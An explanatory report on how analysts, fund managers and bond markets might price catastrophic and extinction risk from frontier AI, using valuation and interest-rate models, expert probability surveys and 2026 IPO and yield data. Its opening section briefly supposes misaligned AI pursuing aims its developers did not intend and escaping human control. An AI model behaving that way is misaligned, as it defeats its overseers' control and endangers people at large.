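# How investment analysts and fund managers reason about catastrophic risk from frontier AI

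## Who the investors are and what risk they are asked to judge

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Many AI researchers, including some senior staff at these companies, think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger. People could misuse an AI system, for example to build a biological weapon. A system could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and humans may lose control of it. People could survive many such catastrophes, so extinction risk, the risk that nobody survives, is only part of the danger.

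Training and running frontier AI models is extremely expensive. In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, sold shares to the public in the two largest offerings on record. Analysts and fund managers now have to decide whether their work should account for the possibility of catastrophe and, if so, where.

### The investors and their incentives

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers. They publish profit forecasts, a rating such as "buy" or "hold", and a price target, usually for the next twelve months. The bank makes most of its money from trading for clients and from underwriting, which means selling new shares on a company's behalf. Fund managers rank analysts in yearly polls, and banks consider those rankings when they set analysts' pay. US rules bar a bank from tying an analyst's pay to a particular underwriting deal, but an analyst who offends a company can still lose access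 to its executives, which clients value.

Independent research firms sell their work to subscribers and do not underwrite shares, so their analysts have no deal to win and can be blunt about a price. Morningstar, one of the best known, rates funds and stocks and owns PitchBook, which provides data on private companies. Keith Snyder of CFRA, another such firm, told Fortune (2026) that he could not reach SpaceX's $2 trillion market value even with "almost comical growth for AI."

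Credit analysts, who work at rating agencies such as S&P and inside bond funds, judge whether a borrower will repay. A lender is owed only the loan and the interest, even if the company's profits rise tenfold, so credit analysts look harder at what could go wrong. Borrowers usually pay the agencies for their ratings, which is a standing conflict of interest.

Asset managers invest other people's money. An active manager picks shares, charges a percentage of the money under management, and has to justify the fee by beating an index, a list of shares that represents the market. According to Morningstar data in ABC News' *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* (2026), only 21% of active US stock funds survived the past decade and beat their average index rival. A manager who avoids AI shares while they rise may lose clients long before any danger becomes apparent. Index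 funds hold whatever is in the index, charge very little, and succeed when they track it closely, and their managers form no view of any single company. Since 2024 Americans have had more money in US index funds than in active ones. Hedge funds charge a fee plus a percentage of the profits, and they can also bet against a company by borrowing its shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price.

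Fund managers invest money for asset owners, which include pension funds, sovereign funds, insurers and endowments. Some asset owners owe pensions to people who will retire in the 2060s, so they invest over decades, but their boards often judge managers on a few years of results. ESG raters, such as MSCI and Morningstar's subsidiary Sustainalytics, sell investors scores for environmental, social and governance matters. Stewardship teams, mostly inside asset managers, vote the shares and talk privately with companies. If a team persuades a company to behave better, every other shareholder benefits as much without paying for the work, which is one reason managers keep these teams small.

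### Ways to own frontier AI

The oldest way to invest in frontier AI is to buy shares in the big listed technology groups. Alphabet owns Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon train their own models. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic, years before either laboratory could sell shares to the public. An investor who buys shares in these groups for their AI also buys into search advertising, office software, social networks or a delivery business.

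SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok model, in early 2026 (Morningstar, *SpaceX*). It listed in June, and its value reached $2.1 trillion on the first day. Snyder attributed 71% of that valuation to xAI, so by that estimate people who buy SpaceX shares are mostly investing in a frontier AI developer.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. It sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for private individuals (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Of all listed shares, Anthropic's come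 closest to a pure investment in frontier AI.

OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said in an interview, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping in September for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It lowered both figures because investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

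Many people will own these companies through index funds, without choosing to. Nasdaq changed its rules in 2026 so that a very large company can enter its Nasdaq 100 index after 15 trading days, and one fund that copies that index holds roughly $477 billion. The S&P 500 is slower. Under the rules in force in June 2026, a company needs twelve months of trading and a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. In May, officials of pension funds in California and New York wrote to SpaceX to object to Elon Musk's voting power, noting that they might become shareholders simply by holding index funds. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutions would "effectively index" the large AI companies by owning a slice of all of them. Nobody investing this way judges Anthropic or xAI separately, on safety or anything else.

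### How analysts value a company

The standard method is discounted cash flow. An analyst forecasts the cash a company will produce each year, counts later cash for less than earlier cash, and adds it all up. The discount rate sets how much less. With cash C in each year and a discount rate r:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a company will produce $10 billion next year and 6% more each year after that, forever, and the discount rate is 10%. The first payment is worth 10/1.10, or about $9.1 billion, today. The tenth payment is $16.9 billion, but ten years of discounting reduce its value today to $6.5 billion. When the growth rate g is constant and lower than the discount rate r, all the payments together are worth C₁/(r − g) today, where C₁ is the first payment. Here that is 10/(0.10 − 0.06), or $250 billion.

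Two features of this example matter for any long-range danger. About 69% of the $250 billion comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year, a period that no analyst can forecast in detail. The valuation is also very sensitive to the discount rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 11% lowers the company's value by a fifth, to $200 billion.

The discount rate starts from the interest on safe government bonds and adds a premium for risk. In textbook theory, investors earn that premium only for systematic risk, which affects most assets together, because they can get rid of other risks by owning many different shares. The same rate is the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer to raise money. In practice, analysts often take a shortcut and compare a company's ratio of price to sales or profits with those of similar companies. The same assumptions about growth and risk are implicit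 in that comparison.

### Three different risks

Investors often speak of several separate dangers as a single "AI risk". Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) opened with an Associated Press summary that put investor fears of an AI bubble next to public anxiety about "lives and livelihoods". That sentence includes three dangers: financial loss from a bubble, loss of life and loss of livelihood.

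The bubble risk is that customers won't pay enough for AI to cover the heavy spending by developers and their suppliers on data centres and chips. Axios noted that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. If revenue falls short, shareholders and lenders lose money, perhaps a lot, and the wider economy may suffer as it does after other investment booms.

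If AI succeeds, companies in other industries, such as software firms, staffing agencies and call centres, could lose business to it, and their workers could lose their jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. For an investor, this is largely a question of which companies to own, since the revenue that one company loses may go to another.

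This report covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the danger to lives. It differs from the risk of a bubble in size and in how it depends on AI's capabilities. Shareholders are disappointed when AI turns out weaker or less useful than they hoped, whereas most accounts of losing control require it to become much stronger. A model that far outperforms its predecessors therefore makes a commercial flop less likely and a loss of control more likely. An investor who reads that "AI fears" have pushed down a share price learns very little without knowing which fear is meant.

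Some professional investors clearly separate extinction risk from commercial and financial risks. In *Anthropic's S-1*, a Morningstar analysis of the company's prospectus and its unusual warnings, Malik Ahmed Khan and Hawthorne (2026) called the talk of human extinction "purely hypothetical" but considered commercial and financial risks, such as failed training runs, real and material. The distinction is sound, but being hypothetical may not be a good reason to leave out extinction risk, because every forecast of cash in 2040 is hypothetical too.

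### The warnings of September 2026

Arguments about extinction had circulated among AI researchers for years before they reached a mass audience, including investors, in a single week. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

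Then Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that he worried about AI systems that help build ever more capable successors. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* included this qualification. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

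Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares, many people took Hubinger's statement for either a blunder or fear marketing. Marketing is an unlikely explanation, since prominent researchers with no stake in Anthropic's listing had given similar numbers for years. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reported little concern about an apocalypse among investors whom reporters asked that week, and the listing went ahead ten weeks later.

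### How high the stated probabilities are

Researchers call such a number a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. People use the term loosely, and some count the collapse of civilization as doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20%, as calling all such estimates wild guesses.

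Amodei's published range of 10 to 25% is for the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as worded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). People could survive such a catastrophe, so the range is not a forecast of extinction. He used vaguer wording in September 2025, when he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

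Other experts give far lower figures. Individual estimates span almost the whole possible range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at below 0.01% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Surveys are a better guide to what experts in general think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey that put the question to AI researchers and received 1,321 answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published another survey, run in May and June 2026, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked a panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, with separate questions for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

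| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within a decade | above 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | no date | 10–25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (median), rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
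| Expert panel, 2026 (median), slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |

Hubinger's estimate stands out more than the percentages alone suggest, because it covers a worse outcome over a shorter period. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 5% chance by 2050 to an event that most people would survive. Hubinger gives more than twice that chance to everyone dying by about 2036. In the 2023 survey, a minority of researchers also gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including AI. The median expert said 6%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, said 1%.

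Smaller disasters look much more likely. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters said 70%. An investor can put a loss of that size into a cash-flow forecast fairly easily. Amodei's range is harder to use because it has no end date, so an investor would have to make one up to turn the range into a yearly probability.

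## What it would mean for an AI catastrophe to be priced

An asset's price includes a risk when the price would change if everyone became sure the event could not happen. Suppose a share trades at $90, and every investor then learns that some feared event is impossible. If the share would rise to $100, the market had priced the risk at $10. If it would stay at $90, investors had ignored the event when valuing the share, however often they talked about it. A risk can be priced for years without causing the share price to move, because the price moves only when investors change their minds about how likely or how costly the event would be.

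The risk of a catastrophe can lower a share's price in two ways. If a share will be worth $100 with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise, its average value, ignoring interest, is $90. A buyer who pays $90 has allowed for the expected loss. A buyer who will pay only $85 also wants a $5 reward for bearing the risk, called a risk premium. Financial economists often call a risk "priced" only when it earns such a premium. But the risk of extinction can lower a price without earning a premium, so for AI it is more useful to call a risk priced whenever it lowers the price.

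Pricing a risk is different from discussing, disclosing or hedging it. An analyst can discuss extinction at length without changing a valuation. A company can disclose a danger in a filing, and buyers may decide it is too small to matter. An investor hedges by holding something that pays out when the loss occurs, as a farmer does by insuring a crop against hail. The farmer no longer bears the loss, but the insurer charges for taking it on, so the risk still has a price.

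### A constant chance of losing everything

The discounted cash flow method needs only one more term to include a catastrophe. Let a company pay cash continuously, starting at a rate of D per year and growing at a rate g, and let r be the discount rate. Now add a hazard rate h, the probability per year that the company and all its future cash disappear, given that they have not disappeared already. The chance that the cash due in year t still arrives is e^(−ht), so the value of the whole stream is

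V = ∫₀^∞ D·e^(gt)·e^(−rt)·e^(−ht) dt = D/(r + h − g)

as long as r + h is greater than g. The hazard rate sits beside the discount rate and has exactly the same effect.

If r = 8%, g = 4% and D = 1, the company is worth 1/0.04, or 25, without a hazard. A 10% chance of ruin per decade means that e^(−10h) = 0.9, so h is about 1.05% per year. If that hazard continues forever, the value is 1/0.0505, or about 19.8, which is 21% lower. The loss exceeds 10% because the risk accumulates beyond the first decade. The company has a 59% chance of lasting fifty years and a 35% chance of lasting a century.

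Many people who fear advanced AI expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when developers first build systems they may not be able to control. If the 10% chance applies only to the first decade, the cash from those ten years is worth 7.85 today instead of 8.24, since much of it arrives before any disaster does. The later cash would be worth 16.76 today without the hazard, but it has only a 90% chance of arriving, which reduces its value to 15.08. The total is about 22.9, only 8% below the original value.

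| Chance of total loss | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | – |
| 10% in the first decade, none afterwards | 22.9 | −8% |
| 10% in the second decade, none before or after | 23.6 | −6% |
| 10% in every decade, for ever | 19.8 | −21% |
| 25% in the first decade, none afterwards | 19.8 | −21% |

An alarming probability of catastrophe can therefore lower a share price only modestly. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade, more than 10%, is among the most alarming published by anyone inside a frontier developer. An investor who put the chance at exactly 10%, and assumed no risk after that decade, would pay 8% less for the shares, and analysts routinely disagree by more than that about next year's profits.

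The table also shows that little can be inferred from a price about the beliefs behind it. A 25% chance of ruin within ten years and a 10% chance in every decade produce the same value, although they are very different forecasts. Faster growth can also cancel the hazard's effect on the value. If AI creates a hazard of 1.05% a year but also raises a company's cash growth from 4% to 5.05%, the value is 25 again. This is a realistic difficulty in the case of a frontier developer, since both the profits and the danger depend on how capable its models become.

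### A danger common to every asset

If a court could shut down one developer, that developer's shares would fall relative to its competitors'. The risk of extinction is much harder to see in prices, because extinction would end the payments on every share, bond and building at once.

Consider two payments due in ten years, one from an AI developer and one from a water company. A 10% chance that nobody is alive to receive them lowers the value of each by 10%, so their relative price stays the same. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove the general result. They use the stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value today of one extra unit of spending in each possible future. After extinction M is zero, because money is useless to the dead. For two assets that pay Y and Y′ on the same date, the ratio of their prices is

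V(Y)/V(Y′) = E[M·Y | M > 0] / E[M·Y′ | M > 0]

The condition M > 0 restricts both averages to futures in which people are alive to spend money, so the probability of extinction cancels out.

The effect of extinction risk does not cancel out when the payments fall on different dates. In the example above, a permanent hazard of 10% per decade took 21% off the value of a company whose cash grows by 4% a year. A company whose cash never grows loses only 12%, because more of its value comes from the near future. But a soft-drink maker and an AI developer that both grow at 4% lose the same percentage, and an ordinary rise in interest rates would also affect both in the same way, so nobody could identify a fear of extinction by comparing AI shares with the rest of the market.

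Investors cannot hedge against extinction because the hedge would have to pay out when no one is left to collect. A contract that promises a billion dollars on the day after humanity dies is worth nothing today, however likely extinction is. Investors can bet that other people will become more afraid, but that bet pays only while markets are open, and it pays just as well if the fear proves groundless. Their other option is to spend their money sooner.

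V falls when h rises whether or not a hedge exists, so extinction risk matters to an investor deciding how much to pay for an asset or how much to save. Some analysts leave it out of valuations because it cannot be hedged. That is reasonable for an investor who is only choosing between assets, since the hazard barely changes their order. An analyst who includes the hazard has to avoid counting it twice. Discount rates start from the interest rate on government bonds, and if bond buyers already allow for extinction, that rate already includes h.

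### Why both growth and extinction should raise interest rates

A payment that is certain as long as people exist still has a 10% chance of being useless if extinction has a 10% chance of coming first. Buyers who believe this will pay less for a government bond, which means that its yield rises. The standard tool for working out how far is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. With a term for extinction it is

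r = δ + h + γg

The letters change meaning slightly here. r is now the real interest rate on a safe loan, with no premium for business risk, and g is the growth of consumption per person. δ measures impatience, the preference for having something now rather than later. γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, a person who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

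Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, set out the welfare calculation behind the hazard term in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He multiplied the well-being of each future year by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. With a constant hazard h, the average of that term t years from now is e^(−ht), so people who expect extinction behave as if they were more impatient. With δ = 1%, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. A 10% chance of extinction per decade raises it to about 4.05%. If the danger ends after the first decade, the risk still adds 1.05 percentage points to the yearly yield on a ten-year bond, but only 0.35 points to the yield on a thirty-year bond.

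Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied the rule to the two extreme outcomes that people predict for advanced AI. If AI obeys its makers and causes explosive growth, people will be far richer later, so they have little reason to save today. If AI kills everyone, savings are worthless. In either case people want to save less and borrow more, so the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. With the values above, growth of 30% a year would mean a real interest rate of 31%.

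The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had first made the argument in an essay on an online forum. In their example, someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of dying out within the year can borrow $10 today at zero interest and expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stops being a bargain for that person only when the rate reaches 100%. In the same essay they also calculated an interest rate from published forecasts. They assumed a yearly chance of transformative AI that starts at 2% and rises to 4%, with a 15% chance that it causes extinction and an 85% chance that it raises growth to 30%. These assumptions gave a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. Actual rates were far lower, so they concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI within decades or were badly wrong.

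Their calculation is much less informative about how dangerous AI will be than about when it will arrive. When they changed the chance of extinction, given that the AI arrives, from 0% to 100%, the interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A decade of 30% growth makes people almost fourteen times richer, and with γ = 1 an extra dollar is then worth about a fourteenth as much to them. People therefore have almost as little reason to save for that future as for one in which they are dead. Even a clear rise in real interest rates would not show whether investors expected extinction or great wealth.

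Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both profits and the discount rate. If a company's cash grows as fast as the economy and we ignore the risk premium, substituting the Ramsey rule into the formula for V gives D/(δ + h + (γ − 1)g). Faster growth then has no effect on the share's value when γ is 1 and lowers it when γ is 2. Chow and colleagues add that a developer may never keep the profits, since a government could seize such a powerful technology.

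### Testing the premises

The argument holds only if savers look ahead, people who understand the danger control enough money, and AI gives nobody a strong new reason to save.

Chow and colleagues collected evidence that individuals respond to the prospect of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills around the age of 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is far less evidence about how people respond to a danger to everybody at once. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving tended to be lower where people were more afraid of nuclear war, but this is a correlation in a small sample, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The premise does not require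 every household to think about AI, however, because bond traders can still set the price if they are less short-sighted than households.

Traders who expect extinction have a weak incentive to trade on that expectation. The obvious trade is to borrow long-term government bonds, sell them and wait for yields to rise. The potential profit is large. According to Chow and colleagues, a rise in yields of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. But the trader has to pay to keep the position open, possibly for many years, and profits only if other investors become afraid in time. If the catastrophe comes without warning, even a trader who predicted it gets nothing. Borrowing money to spend now avoids this problem, but few people can borrow large sums for thirty years at close to the government's interest rate.

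Chow and colleagues reply that markets are good at finding information when billions are at stake. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although officials had released nothing about the use of lithium. Those investors, however, could collect their gains. In a discussion of the essay, *AGI and the EMH*, one reader suggested that if traders do not study the question of AI, the reason may be that they cannot profit from the answer. The second premise is therefore doubtful for extinction, but less so for explosive growth, after which traders would still be alive to spend their gains.

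The theory's account of saving draws the most objections. People save more when the future becomes more uncertain, because they fear a bad outcome more than they welcome an equally large good one. In the standard model this lowers the real interest rate by ½γ²s², where s is the standard deviation of consumption growth. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by two points, which would cancel the increase caused by an extinction hazard of 2% a year.

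AI could also enrich people who save a lot, or who own risky assets, while everyone else worries about their wages and buys safe bonds. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of this kind. In the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Professional opinion is divided too. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, expects that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, through precautionary saving and better government finances. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise them, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, takes the opposite view, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*

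Several of these objections apply only to growth. The economist Philip Trammell showed that if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, and then explosive growth gives them no reason to save less. In a comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a reader points out that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of an extra dollar without stopping it. Even if Trammell's argument holds, the prospect of extinction still raises the interest rate, because people can't use new goods after they die. Chow and colleagues observe that it also raises the rate when people care only about being richer than their neighbours.

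There is good reason to expect extinction risk to raise real interest rates, but the effect is probably small enough to be hard to observe. A 10% chance of extinction per decade adds about one percentage point to real rates, and a 5% chance by 2050 adds about 0.2 points. Estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by roughly one point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not attribute the rise to news about AI, government debt or monetary policy. With a change that large unexplained, economists are unlikely to detect an effect of 0.2 points.

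### Disasters that investors survive

A catastrophe that leaves survivors affects asset prices differently from one that kills everyone. In 2006 the economist Robert Barro published a model of rare disasters, such as world wars and depressions, in which consumption collapses but the survivors keep trading. Their losses make them poorer, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. Investors will therefore accept a low return on an asset that still pays out after a disaster.

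Suppose a disaster has a probability p each year and destroys a fraction b of everyone's consumption. Leaving out ordinary fluctuations, the safe interest rate in a model of this type is

r = δ + γg − p[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

Let p be 1%, b be 40% and γ be 3. A dollar is then worth 4.6 times as much after the disaster as before it, and the safe rate falls by 3.6 percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise the safe rate by one point. If company dividends also fall by 40% in the disaster, investors demand about 1.5 points of extra expected return to hold shares instead of safe bonds. Extinction adds nothing to this risk premium because it wipes out both shares and bonds.

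| | Extinction | Disaster with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe real interest rate | Rises | Falls |
| Premium for holding shares | Unchanged | Rises |
| Value of a hedge | None | High |

This contrast weakens the interest-rate argument more than any objection about growth does. With the numbers above, a survivable disaster needs to be only about 28% as likely as extinction for the two effects on the safe rate to cancel. The smaller AI disasters that the 2026 expert panel thought more likely than not by 2050 would barely change an economy's total consumption. But investors who worry about extinction presumably also worry about engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids. The two fears push the interest rate in opposite directions, so a flat real rate could mean that investors have both fears or neither.

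The risk of a survivable disaster should be easier to detect in market prices than the risk of extinction, because it would make safe bonds and other assets that keep their value more expensive relative to shares. Extinction risk cannot be inferred from that relative price. This reasoning assumes that governments keep paying their debts, which they may not do after a severe enough catastrophe.

AI stocks could be a hedge against AI making an investor's work less valuable. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models an investor who fears this loss. In the model, an AI breakthrough grows the economy by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. At the same time, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their stocks pay most when households most need money, so households bid up the price beforehand.

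With a 1% yearly chance of such a breakthrough and no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one breakthrough in five kills everybody, the figures are 20.5 and 12.0. The premium for AI shares shrinks because they fail as a hedge in the futures where AI kills everybody. An AI system wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface lists the paper's flaws, including an incorrect proposition about when households would block AI development. That error does not affect these prices.

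In Chen's model, a high price for AI shares partly reflects fear about livelihoods, so it does not prove that investors are optimistic, as people often assume. The shares may not be a good hedge against other disasters. If someone used a chatbot to help create a pathogen that caused a pandemic, governments might well shut down AI developers, and their shares would then fall along with everything else. The premium also depends on households being unable to buy the private stakes of founders and early backers. By that logic, the listings of Anthropic and SpaceX should have reduced it a little by letting the public buy in.

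### Fat tails

In the disaster formula, the value of an extra dollar rises steeply as losses grow. With γ = 3, it is 4.6 times its normal level after a 40% loss of consumption, 1,000 times after a 90% loss and a million times after a 99% loss. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that if this probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, the most extreme outcomes dominate the calculation and the expected value of a safe dollar in the future is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. It implies that for some risks the worst cases matter more than any central forecast, even when their probability is tiny.

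In a more extreme version of Chen's model, a breakthrough makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the household's share of it to a twentieth of what it was, so the household's consumption halves. A dollar is then worth 16 times as much to the household, and AI dividends are about 21 times larger. Even if the chance of a breakthrough is only 0.5% a year, the formula gives no finite price for AI shares.

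The main reply to Weitzman is that nobody pays an infinite price for anything. Critics such as William Nordhaus argued that his theorem depends on assuming people would give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, yet people cross roads and take dangerous jobs for modest gains. If the harm of a catastrophe has an upper limit, however high, the price of avoiding it is no longer infinite. That price then depends heavily on where the limit lies, which cannot be determined from market data. The theorem also fits extinction badly, because its result depends on survivors so desperate that an extra dollar is extremely valuable to them, and extinction leaves no survivors. An investor who treats extinction as a 100% loss in the disaster formula would conclude that safe bonds are infinitely valuable, when extinction would make them worthless.

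### What people would pay to avoid it

A price reflects how much cash investors expect to lose, not how much they would give up to stay alive. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In one version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If people's coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 1, they should accept a chance of up to 33%. If γ is 2 or 3, the limit is 2% or less.

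The limit drops so far because a higher γ means that extra wealth adds less to the well-being of people who are already rich. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, so enormous growth can justify a very large risk. When γ is higher, well-being approaches a ceiling, and people who already live comfortably would risk their lives for little gain. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) extends this work and finds the same extreme sensitivity to risk aversion. Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk more than higher incomes would. Jones told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that it could rise from 4% to 25% or more if AI halved death rates.

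In later work Jones calculated how much to spend on reducing the risk. As Leigh reports in the Australian Treasury lecture, some versions of the calculation justify 1% of GDP every year even if future generations count for nothing, and the main version justifies more than 8%. These amounts are based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death, for example by accepting lower wages for safer work. The formula for V leaves out that willingness to pay and counts extinction only as a loss of future dividends. A market could therefore estimate a 10% risk of extinction perfectly and mark a company down by 8%, even though the same shareholders would not accept that risk to their own lives for any amount the company could offer.

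## What market prices show so far

Fear of extinction should raise real interest rates, so a natural place to look for it is the market for inflation-linked government bonds, such as the US Treasury bonds called TIPS. Payments on TIPS rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate, and it changes daily as investors trade them. Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* that a ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% in early December 2026.

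### High real yields, with many possible causes

Thirty-year bonds are more informative about a danger that may be decades away. At an auction in August 2026, buyers of thirty-year TIPS got a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). In November 2021 the thirty-year real yield was as low as −0.44%, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), so buyers then were accepting a small guaranteed loss of purchasing power.

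If fear of extinction explained that whole rise of 3.4 percentage points, bond buyers would have gone from expecting no danger to expecting a 64% chance that humanity dies out within thirty years. No survey of experts comes near that figure. If faster growth explained it, they would have to expect consumption to grow 3.4 percentage points a year faster for three decades (with γ = 1). Most of the rise must have other causes. In 2021 the Federal Reserve was still buying bonds to support the economy after the pandemic. Tipswatch attributes the rise during 2026 to inflation from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Robertson (2026) reports in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real yields across the major economies reached their highest in more than a decade that summer, while AI companies and governments were selling more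 bonds.

AI can raise real yields even if nobody expects doom or abundance, because a company that borrows to build data centres competes for savings with every other borrower. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that this effect is large. In the first week of November, AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, yet long-term Treasury yields barely moved. Brooks concluded that government deficits, and the risk they create for lenders, had pushed yields up. One week is weak evidence, though, because companies rarely cancel planned borrowing when their shares fall.

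TIPS yields also move for reasons mostly unrelated to the distant future. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That month investors became less willing to pay for protection against inflation, which lowers the price of TIPS and raises their yield. The Chinese news site 金融界, in *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), linked this to cheaper oil, the fall in AI shares and central banks that seemed more willing to raise rates. The ten-day rise of 0.29 percentage points was larger than the 0.2 points that a 5% chance of extinction by 2050 would add.

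The August auction rate is close to the 2.8% that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated for a world without transformative AI, and far below the 5.9% they calculated for a world where people expect it. But the 2.8% baseline is too unreliable to show that bond buyers give such AI almost no chance, because the actual rate in 2021 was more than three points below it.

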